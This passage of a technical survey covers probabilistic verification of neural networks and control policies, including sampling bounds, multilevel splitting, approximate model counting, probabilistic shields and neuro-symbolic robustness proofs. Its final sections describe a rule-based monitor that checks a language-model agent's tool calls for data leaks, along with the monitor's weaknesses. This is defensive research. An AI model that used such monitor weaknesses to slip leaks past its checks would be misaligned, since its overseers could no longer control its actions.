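| Clear | 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162 | 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 |
| Fog | 0.1 × 0.3253 = 0.0325 | 0.1 × 0.064 = 0.0064 |

The violation probability is their sum, about 0.237.

Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, write each ReLU as the condition "if z > 0 then z, else 0" and combine these conditions with the safety property. The same language can express decision trees and several copies of a network, so users can ask questions that most verifiers do not support. For example, they trained a small network to predict whether someone earns more than $35,000 from hourly wage, weekly hours and years of experience. The network was 90% accurate, but on about 20% of the input space it violated the rule that a higher wage can't make a high income less likely.

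Exact computation is slow because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and computing the exact volume of even one region is hard when there are many inputs. *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) presents an algorithm that needs far fewer integrals, but notes that integration can remain the bottleneck. Estimating the integrals from random samples would help, but the answer would no longer be exact.

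Morettin and colleagues kept integration manageable by using only three inputs. Their main test network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons. For each of 100 test points, they checked whether the network had less than a 10% probability of classifying a nearby input differently. When each input could vary by 0.1, the check took an average of 276 seconds per point. Finding stable neurons beforehand with bound propagation cut the average to 71 seconds. With a variation of 0.2, points that failed the check took an average of 84 minutes, or 46 minutes when the program split the problem into parts and stopped as soon as the total probability passed 10%.

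### How these methods compare with compilation

The three approaches suit different networks and distributions.

| | Compilation | Bound propagation with boxes | Weighted model integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | binarized networks and other small networks with 0/1 inputs | most common kinds, but with few inputs | ReLU networks with few neurons and very few inputs |
| Distributions | independent bits or a Bayesian network | any for which the probability of a box is computable | piecewise polynomial densities, combined with true-or-false variables |
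| Does the gap close? | yes, once compilation finishes | yes for finitely many inputs, otherwise only in the limit | yes |
| Reuse with new probabilities | one pass through the circuit | possible if the program stores its boxes | the regions may be reusable, but the integrals change |

Compilation gives no result until it finishes, so BDD4BNN has no answer for a network that it fails to compile in eight hours. Branch and bound has a valid interval for the violation probability after the first few seconds. For continuous inputs that interval never shrinks to a point, but it can still prove that the probability is below a given limit, unless the two are equal.

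Branch and bound could offer some of the reuse that is compilation's main advantage. The program of Boetius and colleagues adds each decided box to a running total and then discards it. If it kept the boxes, they would form a simple compiled circuit. Each box is an AND of conditions on different inputs, so it is decomposable, and the boxes do not overlap, so their OR is deterministic.

In the two-neuron example, suppose a better second sensor gives stronger readings, with density 2y instead of a uniform density. Reweighting the stored boxes of side 1/8 bounds the violation probability between 0.021 and 0.096 without another pass through the network, and the exact value is about 0.051. The upper bound is more than four times the lower bound, up from about twice for the original sensor, because the original search chose its boxes for a different distribution. A compiled circuit, by contrast,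 gives an exact answer for any weights.

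## What do sampling and approximate counting offer instead?

Compilation, model checking and bound propagation must account for everything a policy could do. Sampling, also known as Monte Carlo estimation, only requires running the policy on inputs drawn from the stated distribution, or through whole simulated trips, but it needs many runs when violations are rare. Approximate counting also relies on random choices and works much better for rare violations, but it requires the network as a logical formula.

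### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a policy completes N independent runs without a violation. If its violation probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from ln 20, which is 2.996. Showing that the violation probability is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean runs. The size of the network affects only how long each run takes. Three million passes through a small network take seconds at most, but it is not feasible to do that many test drives.

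One violation among the N runs raises the bound to about 4.7/N, so the tester would need 4.7 million runs in total to reach a bound of one in a million. Fixing the number of runs in advance also matters. If the violation probability is exactly one in a million, a batch of three million runs has a 5% chance of containing no violations. A tester who starts again after each failed batch has a 40% chance of getting at least one batch with no violations in ten attempts.

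To estimate a probability instead of just bounding it from above, Marzari and Marchesini use Hoeffding's inequality. For an absolute error of ε and a failure chance of δ, this many samples are enough, whatever the true value is:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 18,400 samples. For ε = 10⁻⁶ it requires 1.8 trillion, far more than the three million failure-free runs that give an upper bound of 10⁻⁶. It requires more samples than necessary for rare events because it also has to cover probabilities near one half, where estimates vary most.

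A small relative error also takes many runs when violations are rare. An estimate within 10% of the true value, at 95% confidence, takes about 384 · (1 − p)/p runs, where p is the violation probability. For the vehicle with three sensors, p = 0.098, so that is about 3,500 runs. The vehicle with 100 sensors brakes if at least 50 fire. If each fires independently with probability 0.7, the violation probability is about 9.0 × 10⁻⁶, and the same accuracy takes about 43 million runs. The compiled diagram gives the exact value in one pass over 2,550 nodes.

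### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. It needs a score that shows how close an input is to a violation. In the example with 100 sensors, the score can be the number of silent sensors, and a violation occurs at 51. The violation probability is then a product:

P(at least 36 silent) × P(at least 41, given 36) × P(at least 45, given 41) × P(at least 48, given 45) × P(at least 51, given 48)

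= 0.116 × 0.108 × 0.087 × 0.108 × 0.077 ≈ 9.0 × 10⁻⁶.

With 10,000 samples per factor, each factor is easy to estimate to within a few percent. Ordinary sampling with the same total of 50,000 samples would produce 0.45 violations on average.

The difficulty is to draw samples that have already reached a given level. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted an existing solution to neural networks:

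1. Draw 10,000 inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that about a tenth of the inputs reach it. If a tenth or more already violate the property, use the violation threshold itself.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy through 1,000 small random steps. For uniformly distributed inputs, this means refusing any step that leaves the permitted range or falls below the level.
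5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the violation threshold, then multiply the fractions.

A probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about six levels and one of 10⁻¹² about twelve, so making violations a million times rarer only doubles the computation, whereas plain sampling would need a million times as much. The procedure would never end if violations were impossible, so Webb and colleagues stop it and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

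Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had used exact verifiers to check 500 properties of this network and found that 172 could be violated. Splitting found a violation for all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion inputs per property missed eight. Those misses are consistent with the rule for clean runs, because 10 billion clean samples only show that the violation probability is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling. Webb and colleagues also applied splitting to an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

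Any violation that splitting finds is real, but splitting's estimate of the violation probability has no guarantee as simple as 3/N. The estimate is correct on average if the copies are perfect samples from the inputs above each level and the score varies continuously. In practice, the copies aren't perfect samples because they stay somewhat similar to the inputs they came from. A binarized network also breaks the second condition, because it has finitely many inputs and therefore finitely many scores.

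The score must also lead towards the violations. Suppose a policy drives into obstacles only when a few readings form one particular pattern, and behaves normally for all similar readings. The scores near that pattern don't reveal it, so splitting, like plain sampling, is likely to miss it. Webb and colleagues warn that their method may be unsuitable against an adversary, who would look for such inputs.

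### Counting with random parity constraints

A satisfiability solver can find a single unsafe input among 2⁶⁴ without luck or a score to guide the search. Approximate counters use this ability to estimate the number of unsafe inputs. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Valiant's work on formulas with a unique solution.

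The main tool is a random parity constraint. The program includes each variable with probability ½, then flips a coin to decide whether the number of true variables among those chosen must be even or odd. Any assignment satisfies this constraint with probability ½, so the constraint removes about half of the solutions. After m constraints, about 1/2ᵐ of the solutions remain. If a solver then finds c solutions, the estimate for the original formula is c · 2ᵐ.

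The three-sensor vehicle has four unsafe patterns, one with all sensors silent and three with exactly one sensor firing. Suppose the constraint requires an even number of sensors A and B to fire. Two patterns remain (all silent, and C alone), so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, which is correct. If the constraint instead requires an even number of all three sensors to fire, only the silent pattern remains, and the estimate is 1 × 2 = 2.

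Such errors shrink when more solutions remain. Any two different assignments satisfy a random parity constraint independently. If μ solutions remain on average, the standard deviation of their number is therefore at most √μ, so the relative error is at most 1/√μ, or about 12% for μ = 72.

Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013), in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*, turned the idea into ApproxMC, a program that handled formulas with tens of thousands of variables. Earlier practical programs gave only a lower or an upper bound, or no guarantee at all. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, describe a later version, which works as follows:

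1. Compute a threshold from the permitted error ε: 9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)². This is about 72 for ε = 0.8 and about 1,300 for ε = 0.1.
2. Ask the solver for solutions of the formula. If there are fewer than the threshold, return their exact number.
3. Otherwise, add random parity constraints until fewer solutions than the threshold remain. Count them and multiply by 2ᵐ.
4. Repeat step 3 with new constraints and return the median of the results.

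The median makes large errors unlikely. If each round is within the permitted range with probability 0.8, the median of nine rounds is outside it with probability of at most 2%, because at least five rounds would have to fail. The guarantee for the final count c is

Pr[ true count/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) · true count ] ≥ 1 − δ.

ApproxMC bounds the relative error of its count, however rare the solutions are. Suppose a network has 64 binary inputs and 2²⁴ of its 2⁶⁴ possible inputs are unsafe, a share of about 9 × 10⁻¹³. Plain sampling would need about a trillion samples to find one unsafe input. ApproxMC needs about 18 parity constraints to reduce the 17 million unsafe inputs to 64. With ε = 0.8, its estimate would be between 9.3 and 30.2 million at the chosen confidence level.

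ApproxMC makes few calls to its solver, but a single call may take exponential time. Baluta and colleagues showed how to turn any formula into a binarized network with exactly as many violations as the formula has models, so approximate counting is NP-hard for these networks too.

ApproxMC gives every input the same weight, but for independent inputs, extra variables can represent other probabilities. A sensor that fires with probability 0.75 can be modeled as firing when at least one of two fair coins lands heads. For a probability of 0.7, eight coins give 179/256, or about 0.699. ApproxMC then counts unsafe coin outcomes instead of unsafe sensor patterns, which requires a larger formula.

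### From NPAQ to certified counts

NPAQ, a program by Baluta and colleagues, was the first to apply this method to neural networks. It translates each neuron's cardinality constraint into clauses that describe a sorting circuit. The circuit moves the true inputs to the front, and the neuron is true if position k holds a true value. The circuits add many helper variables, so NPAQ uses projected counting to count only distinct network inputs. The largest formulas had about 3.5 million variables.

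Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on networks with up to three internal layers and 51,410 parameters. It answered 97.1% of 1,056 counting questions within 24 hours each. Some of these questions left 66 or 96 input bits free, which was more than BDD4BNN could handle. On small regions around an image, however, BDD4BNN was usually much faster.

On three questions about bias in income predictions, reducing the error tolerance ε from 0.8 to 0.1 made NPAQ about 16 times slower but hardly changed its estimates. The slowdown was roughly in line with the 18-fold increase in the threshold.

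Parity counting is most useful when violations are rare, but they were not rare in many of NPAQ's tests. In the tests of robustness to changed pixels, the average share of misclassified images was between 10% and 39%, depending on the network and the number of changed pixels. For a true share of 10%, 50 random images give an estimate within a factor of 1.8 about 86% of the time, slightly better than the 80% that NPAQ guaranteed. The regions tested also contained at most about 75 million images, few enough to run a small network on every one.

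In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) made this kind of counting faster and easier to trust. For each neuron, their solver tracks how many input literals are true and how many are undecided, instead of translating the neuron into clauses. For example, the vehicle with three sensors needs at least two of them to fire before it brakes. If the solver assumes that the vehicle brakes and that A is silent, no literal is true yet and two are undecided, so it infers that B and C must both fire.

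The benchmark had 960 robustness questions from Baluta and colleagues, with ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and a limit of 5,000 seconds. The table shows how many questions each version completed.

| | Neurons translated into clauses | Neurons kept as counting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Counted without a certificate | 770 | 868 |
| Counted with a certificate | 663 | 832 |
| Certificate also checked | 41 (4%) | 827 (86%) |

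Ganak, an exact counter that used the clauses, finished 424 questions. On the questions where both approaches produced a checked certificate, of which there were at most 41, the new approach was 218 times faster on average. The older approach did badly because its certificates had to record the values of all the helper variables. Yang and colleagues did not compare their program with BDD4BNN.

A certificate combines a general proof with a record of the specific run. The general proof, checked by computer, shows that the algorithm meets its guarantee if its random bits are fair. Tan and colleagues wrote this proof for ordinary formulas, and Yang and colleagues extended it to formulas with neurons. The record lists the solutions that remained after the parity constraints and the number of constraints. A separate program confirms that each solution is genuine and checks a proof that no others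 remain.

The checks exposed errors. When a neuron's output is false, the solver of Yang and colleagues rewrites the neuron's rule by negating its inputs. A bug left part of the solver's bookkeeping unchanged, so the solver derived false conclusions. This bug would have been hard to find with conventional testing. Tan and colleagues had earlier found another bug in the underlying solver and a slight bias in ApproxMC's random bits.

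A correct certificate proves that the program followed the algorithm with the parity constraints it drew, but those constraints may by chance give a count far from the true one. With δ = 0.2, up to one certified count in five may be wrong by more than a factor of 1.8, and there is no way to tell which from the certificates. Actual errors tend to be much smaller, as Zhang and colleagues found when they compared NPAQ with exact counts. Lowering δ also takes fairly little extra computation, since the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

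### Randomized counting for ordinary networks

Parity constraints suit binary inputs. For networks with continuous inputs, Marzari and colleagues developed CountingProVe, which first runs their exact counter for a fraction of a second. If the counter doesn't finish, CountingProVe samples some unsafe inputs, splits the input space so that about half of them lie on each side, and flips a coin to choose which side to keep. It repeats this until the exact counter can finish on what remains.

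After s cuts, each unsafe input has survived with probability 1/2ˢ. If the surviving unsafe inputs make up a share u of the original space, then 2ˢ · u is correct on average, however badly the program chose its cuts. A single result may still be far too high, so the program runs 350 rounds, multiplies each result by 2^(−0.02), or about 0.986, and reports the smallest value as a lower bound on the unsafe share. By Markov's inequality, each reduced value exceeds the true share with probability below 0.986. The reported value is too high only if all 350 are, which has a probability below 0.986³⁵⁰, or less than 1%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the unsafe share.

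These bounds can be loose because neighbouring inputs usually end up on the same side of a cut. Parity constraints separate neighbouring inputs, so ApproxMC can guarantee an estimate that is neither far above nor far below the true count.

On a network with two inputs, the exact counter took 234 minutes to find that 20.78% of inputs were unsafe, while CountingProVe took 42 minutes to give an interval of 19.7% to 22.6%. On one of the ACAS Xu networks, where the exact counter had timed out, CountingProVe took four hours to give an interval of 2.35% to 5.22%. Plain sampling would have been a better choice for that network, because Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of the same width with 99% confidence from about 13,000 random inputs, and running the network on them takes a moment. CountingProVe might do better when unsafe inputs are too rare to sample, but the lowest rates in these experiments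 were well above that level.

Other methods from the same group use sampling to find safe regions. As with the rule for clean runs, if 1,000 random inputs from a box are all safe, then at least 99.5% of the box is safe with over 99% confidence. An accepted box may still contain unsafe inputs, and testing more boxes raises the chance of accepting one that falls below 99.5%. Among 1,000 boxes that are each just under 99.5% safe, about seven would pass by chance.

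### Sampling policies with memory

Sampling also works for policies with memory, which most exact methods exclude. A recurrent network stores information about earlier observations in a list of numbers called the hidden state, so its action depends on both that list and the current observation. Many hidden states never occur in practice, and an analysis that includes them can report violations that the agent would never commit.

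RNN-ProVe, a program Marzari and Marchesini presented in May 2026, is designed to exclude impossible hidden states. It records the hidden states that occur during training and uses them to train a classifier to predict whether a hidden state could occur in a given situation. It then draws random hidden states, keeps those classified as possible, and measures how often the policy would choose an unsafe action. The stated error is the sum of the classifier's measured error rate and two sampling errors from Hoeffding's inequality.

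The tests used small recurrent networks that steer an agent around obstacles on a grid. The baseline computed the unsafe share with bound propagation instead of sampling.

| Grid | Baseline | RNN-ProVe, with error at 99% confidence | Sampling without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% ± 1.0 points in 0.03 s | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% ± 1.05 points in 0.02 s | 21.24% |
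| 16 × 16 | no result in 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61 points in 0.02 s | 4.94% |

On the 4 × 4 grid, the baseline used the exact set of possible hidden states, so the close agreement suggests that the classifier worked well there. The last column shows how misleading the result is without the classifier. On the largest grid, the method guarantees only that the unsafe share is below 3.4%, although the estimate is under 1%. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their method is less effective when violations are extremely rare.

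The guarantee also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on randomly drawn hidden states as on its validation data. RNN-ProVe weights all accepted hidden states equally, although in practice the agent encounters some far more often than others. Simulating whole runs avoids both problems, since each hidden state then occurs as often as it would in practice, but it gives little information about situations that the agent rarely reaches.

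Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, sample whole runs. From 1,000 runs of a simulated four-legged robot, they bounded the violation probability between 0.11 and 0.41. They then trained the policy further, starting from situations likely to lead to states of uncertain safety, and the bounds narrowed to between 0.09 and 0.18. They assume that runs sampled during training are representative of those in deployment, and taking more samples cannot correct for a simulator that differs from the real world.

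### Choosing a method

| Case | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large network or policy with memory, fast simulator, acceptable risk of one in a million or more | plain sampling | the number of runs does not depend on the network's size |
| Rarer violations, with a score that rises gradually towards them | multilevel splitting | the cost grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, but the estimate has no simple confidence bound |
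| Binarized network with many free inputs and rare violations | parity counting | it bounds the relative error, as long as the solver can cope |
| Small binarized network or small input region, with many sensor specifications to compare | compilation | one circuit gives exact answers for all of them |
| Ordinary network with few inputs, where a bound must hold with certainty | bound propagation | it gives a valid interval at any time |
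| Known environment with few enough states to list | model checking of the induced chain | it covers many steps without sampling error |
| An adversary who chooses the inputs | a yes-or-no verifier | even one unsafe input is too many |

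## Can logic be compiled around a network too large to compile?

BDD4BNN failed on a network with 64 free inputs, so compiling a camera network with millions of weights is infeasible. But the safety rules that use such a network's outputs may still be small. One option is to leave the network as it is and compile only the rules into a circuit. The network's outputs are then used as weights in the circuit, where they are the probabilities of named facts such as "there is an obstacle ahead".

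Suppose a camera network gives "obstacle ahead" a probability of 0.8, and a vehicle that continues towards an obstacle crashes with probability 0.9. The rules give a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 that continuing leads to a crash. This result is exact given the two inputs, but the inputs may be wrong. If only half of the images that the network rates at 0.8 show an obstacle, the correct probability is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the mistake cannot be detected from the circuit.

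### Making unsafe actions less likely

A shield checks an agent's actions while the agent runs. The shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) prevent actions that would violate a logical specification, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses. They need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations, and they treat every action as either safe or unsafe.

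Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use probabilities instead. Their shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b),

where b runs over all actions. In the camera example, continuing is safe with probability 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Suppose braking is always safe and the policy prefers to continue.

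| Action | Policy | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continue | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.168 | 0.168/0.568 = 0.296 |
| brake | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4/0.568 = 0.704 |

The probability of a safe decision rises from 0.568 to 0.296 × 0.28 + 0.704 = 0.787. Reweighting cannot lower it, because the new value is the average of the squared safety probabilities divided by their plain average, and an average of squares is at least the square of the average. But the vehicle still continues 30% of the time, with a 72% chance of crashing when it does. The shield makes a dangerous action rarer but forbids it only if the rules give it a safety probability of zero.

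The rules are written in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilistic facts. A compiler turns them into a circuit once, and the networks supply new weights at each step. The circuit's derivatives show how a change in the policy would affect safety, so the training algorithm can adjust the policy with the shield in place. Training also adds a penalty of −log P(safe) for the shielded policy, which pushes the underlying policy towards safer choices.

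Yang and colleagues tested this in three simple games. In two, the agent collects stars while avoiding fires, which stay still in one game and move in the other. In the third, it drives a racing car that must stay off the grass. The sensors were neural networks with an accuracy above 99%. During training, agents with the probabilistic shield committed 51.3% fewer violations than agents without a shield, and 24.5% fewer than agents whose shield rounded each sensor reading to 0 or 1 and rejected unsafe actions. They also earned slightly higher rewards than either group.

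With perfect sensors, the reduction compared with unshielded agents was almost the same, 50.2%. This suggests that many of the remaining violations came from what the rules left out. In the racing game, for example, the rules did not account for the car's inertia. The rejecting shield did especially badly there, with 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors.

### Looking more than one step ahead

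A shield that considers only the next step may act too late, as when a car is already going too fast to stop. The rules can cover several steps, but the circuit then grows quickly. Yang and colleagues measured this in the game with moving fires.

| Steps covered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Circuit size | 116 | 1,073 | 8,246 | 373,676 |
| Time to compile | 0.29 s | 0.70 s | 1.70 s | 15.94 s |
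| Time to evaluate | 0.01 s | 0.08 s | 0.66 s | 27.39 s |
| Violations (normalized) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 | not reported |

The second step improved safety the most. With four steps, compilation took 16 seconds, but evaluation took 27 seconds, which is far too slow because the agent has to evaluate before every move.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the one-step circuit but has the agent choose between whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. A second neural network learns to predict the probability that a manoeuvre will be safe from start to finish. Its training signal comes from multiplying the one-step safety probabilities along the way. In a simulated town where the agent had to repeat its last move with probability 0.3, this method reduced violations by 98% compared with one-step shielding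 if the second network was trained in advance, and by 75% if it learned alongside the policy. However, the safety probability of a manoeuvre is no longer exact, because a neural network estimates it.

Sometimes even the rules for a single decision are too large to compile. AIhub's *learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes how to use an unfinished compilation. One circuit represents the satisfying assignments found so far, and another the non-satisfying assignments. Together they bound the true probability from below and above, much as the decided boxes do in branch and bound.

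### Bounds through a network and its rules

A small change to an image can change a network's outputs, and therefore the probability that the circuit computes from them. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) bounds this effect when every pixel may change by up to ε. A compiled circuit only adds, subtracts and multiplies, so the paper appends it to the network as extra layers. An ordinary bound-propagation tool then propagates intervals through the network and the circuit together.

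Their main example has two networks that receive the same dashcam image. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rules require the vehicle to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of the two actions. The compiled rules give

P(rules hold) = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front),

where each name stands for a network output. If these outputs are 0.7 for brake, 0.3 for accelerate, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. The formula treats braking and accelerating as alternatives. Treating them as independent facts would give only 0.497, because the vehicle could then do both or neither. The difference matters here, since Manginas and colleagues require a probability above 0.5.

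Suppose that, over all permitted changes to the image, brake stays between 0.6 and 0.8, accelerate between 0.2 and 0.4, red light between 0.5 and 0.7, and car between 0.7 and 0.9. Interval arithmetic puts the result between 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606 and 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.86. The exact range is narrower, 0.612 to 0.83, because the two action probabilities always add up to 1. The looser bounds are still enough to prove that the result stays above 0.5.

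Finding the exact range can be hard even after compilation. The extremes occur where every input probability is at one end of its interval, which leaves up to 2ⁿ combinations for n inputs. Checking each one takes a quick pass through the compiled circuit instead of a new weighted count, but there may be too many to try. For some rules the worst combination is obvious. For example, the vehicle with three sensors is most likely to violate its rule when every sensor is as unreliable as its interval allows. The published version of the paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), reports that a decision version of the problem is complete for NP^PP, a class of search problems in which checking a single candidate can be as hard as counting.

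Manginas and colleagues tested how much accuracy the intervals lose, using a network that reads handwritten digits and a circuit that computes the probability of each possible sum. They compared their method with a hybrid that used intervals for the network but a solver to find the exact range of the circuit's output. The table gives the average bounds on the probability of the correct sum for ε = 0.001 and the share of test cases in which each method proved that the answer could not change.

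| Digits added | Intervals throughout | Proved | Exact range through the circuit | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.982 | 90.60% | 0.871–0.981 | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.974 | 86.11% | 0.815–0.972 | 86.17% |
| 4 | 0.763–0.965 | 81.21% | 0.764–0.962 | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716–0.958 | 76.67% | 0.731–0.928 | 78.31% |

The intervals lose little precision, although the gap widens as the circuit grows. They are also much faster to compute. With five digits and ε = 0.01, the hybrid did not finish any case in 72 hours, even though its solver could use up to 1,024 threads and the interval method used one. Marabou, a solver-based verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone, several orders of magnitude longer than the interval method took for the network and circuit together.

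The driving test used color images of 240 × 320 pixels, or 230,400 input values, and two six-layer networks. Checking an image took about 0.09 seconds. The method proved that the rules would still hold for 96.8% of images with ε = 0.00001 and for 82.6% with ε = 0.0001, but for none with ε = 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest ε is about a quarter of the smallest step that an 8-bit camera can record. The bounds may be too loose, so the failures do not show that the system is fragile. Since the circuit is tiny in this test, most of the looseness comes from the networks.

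A proof of this kind also depends on what the networks detect. Suppose there is a red light, but the detector gives it a probability of only 0.05 and gives a car in front 0.02, while the other network accelerates with probability 0.9. The rules then hold with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.94, although the vehicle is about to run a red light. The proof shows only that the two networks' outputs are consistent with each other under the rules, so either network can still be wrong about the road.

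### Rules for an agent's tool calls

The same approach works for agents built on language models, which are much too large to compile. Such an agent acts by calling tools, for example to read a file or send an email, and a monitor can check each call before it runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and its collaborators, describes a monitor that uses logical rules to track sensitive data through a sequence of calls. Fallible detectors supply the probabilities of the basic facts used by the rules.

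In their main example, an agent removes sensitive data from file a, merges the result with file b, and sends the merged file to another company. A detector gives a 90% probability that file a contains sensitive data and 20% for file b. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. Let A and B mean that the files are sensitive and F that redaction fails. The agent leaks sensitive data if

(A ∧ F) ∨ B.

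If the three facts are independent, weighted model counting gives a leak probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.272. Solko-Breslin and colleagues object that nothing justifies this assumption. The redaction tool might fail only when file a is sensitive and file b is not, in which case the probability of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would then mistakenly allow this one if it used the 0.272 estimate.

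The error can be much larger when a tool is used repeatedly. If the agent redacts the same file twice, assuming independence gives a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true probability may still be 0.1.

Rounding each detector's output to yes or no avoids having to assume independence but discards information. Suppose two messages contain confidential information with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that rounds at a threshold of 0.5 would treat both as harmless. But the probability that at least one contains confidential information is 0.59 if they are independent, and anything from 0.45 to 0.70 if their correlation is unknown.

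### What unknown correlation does to the three sensors

The vehicle's sensors fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a violation occurs when at least two fail together. These failure rates alone are consistent with a wide range of violation probabilities.

| How the failures are related | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| No two sensors ever fail together | 0 |
| Independent | 0.098 |
| Shared fog, as in the earlier example | 0.1205 |
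| B fails whenever A does, and C whenever B does | 0.2 |
| A and C fail together with probability 0.1, B and C with probability 0.2 | 0.3 |

No joint distribution with these failure rates can make the probability of a violation exceed 0.3. The average number of failures is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, and each violation requires at least two failures, so the probability is at most 0.6/2. In the worst case, whenever any sensor fails, exactly two fail. A violation is therefore more likely in this case than when the failures overlap as much as possible.

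Redundancy widens the range of possible violation probabilities. If each of 100 sensors fails with probability 0.3 and a violation requires at least 51 failures, the violation probability is 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ when failures are independent. If the correlation is unknown, the same argument as before gives an upper limit of 30/51, or about 0.59, which is reached if a random group of 51 sensors fails together 59% of the time. The larger system's low violation probability therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that its sensors fail independently. A compiled circuit can compute the probability exactly under that assumption, but it provides no evidence that the assumption holds.

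### An upper bound for any correlation

A linear program finds the worst case by maximizing the total probability of the unsafe combinations of facts, subject to linear constraints. It has one unknown for each combination's probability. With n facts there are 2ⁿ unknowns, so this is feasible only for small problems.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. This is enough to express the rules, because any rule can be split into steps that combine at most two facts. This gives a semidefinite program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time. The program may allow sets of pair probabilities that no real distribution could produce, so its maximum can be too high but, apart from numerical error, never too low.

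They tested the method on 197 sequences of terminal commands and 377 sequences of tool calls, leaving out those with more than 12 facts and rules in total so they could compute the exact worst case. The table shows the results for a risk limit of 0.5. "Caught" is the share of sequences above the limit that each method blocked, and "justified" is the share of its blocks that were correct.

| Method | Terminal: caught | Terminal: justified | Tools: caught | Tools: justified |
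|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier method with sound bounds | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling with independent facts | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Rounding each fact to yes or no | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

The semidefinite bound took an average of 0.2 seconds on the terminal commands and 0.3 seconds on the tool calls, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. But on six harder problems about leaks in cryptographic software, it took 1.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 for Praline.

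These figures overstate the harm of assuming independence. A sequence counted as unsafe if its worst-case risk was above the limit, so a method that did not look for the worst case was bound to miss some. The sampling method also drew its detector probabilities from inside randomly generated intervals. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues used the upper ends of the intervals instead, sampling caught 83% of the unsafe terminal sequences at the same limit, and 96% at a limit of 0.2. Because the intervals were artificial, the tests do not measure how many real leaks any of the methods would prevent.

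Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. In another test, all input files were known to be positively correlated, which lowers the chance that at least one is sensitive. At a limit of 0.2, only 61% of the blocks based on independent sampling were justified, compared with 98% of those based on the semidefinite bound, which accounted for the correlation.

A bound that holds for any correlation becomes useless for long sequences, which is its main weakness. If an agent merges 100 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.01, the worst-case risk is 1, whereas it would be 0.63 if the files were independent. The method needs a rule for every tool, which is hard to provide when agents write and run their own scripts. It also assumes that an attacker cannot make the detectors fail more often than their stated rates.

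### Encoding or learning the dependence

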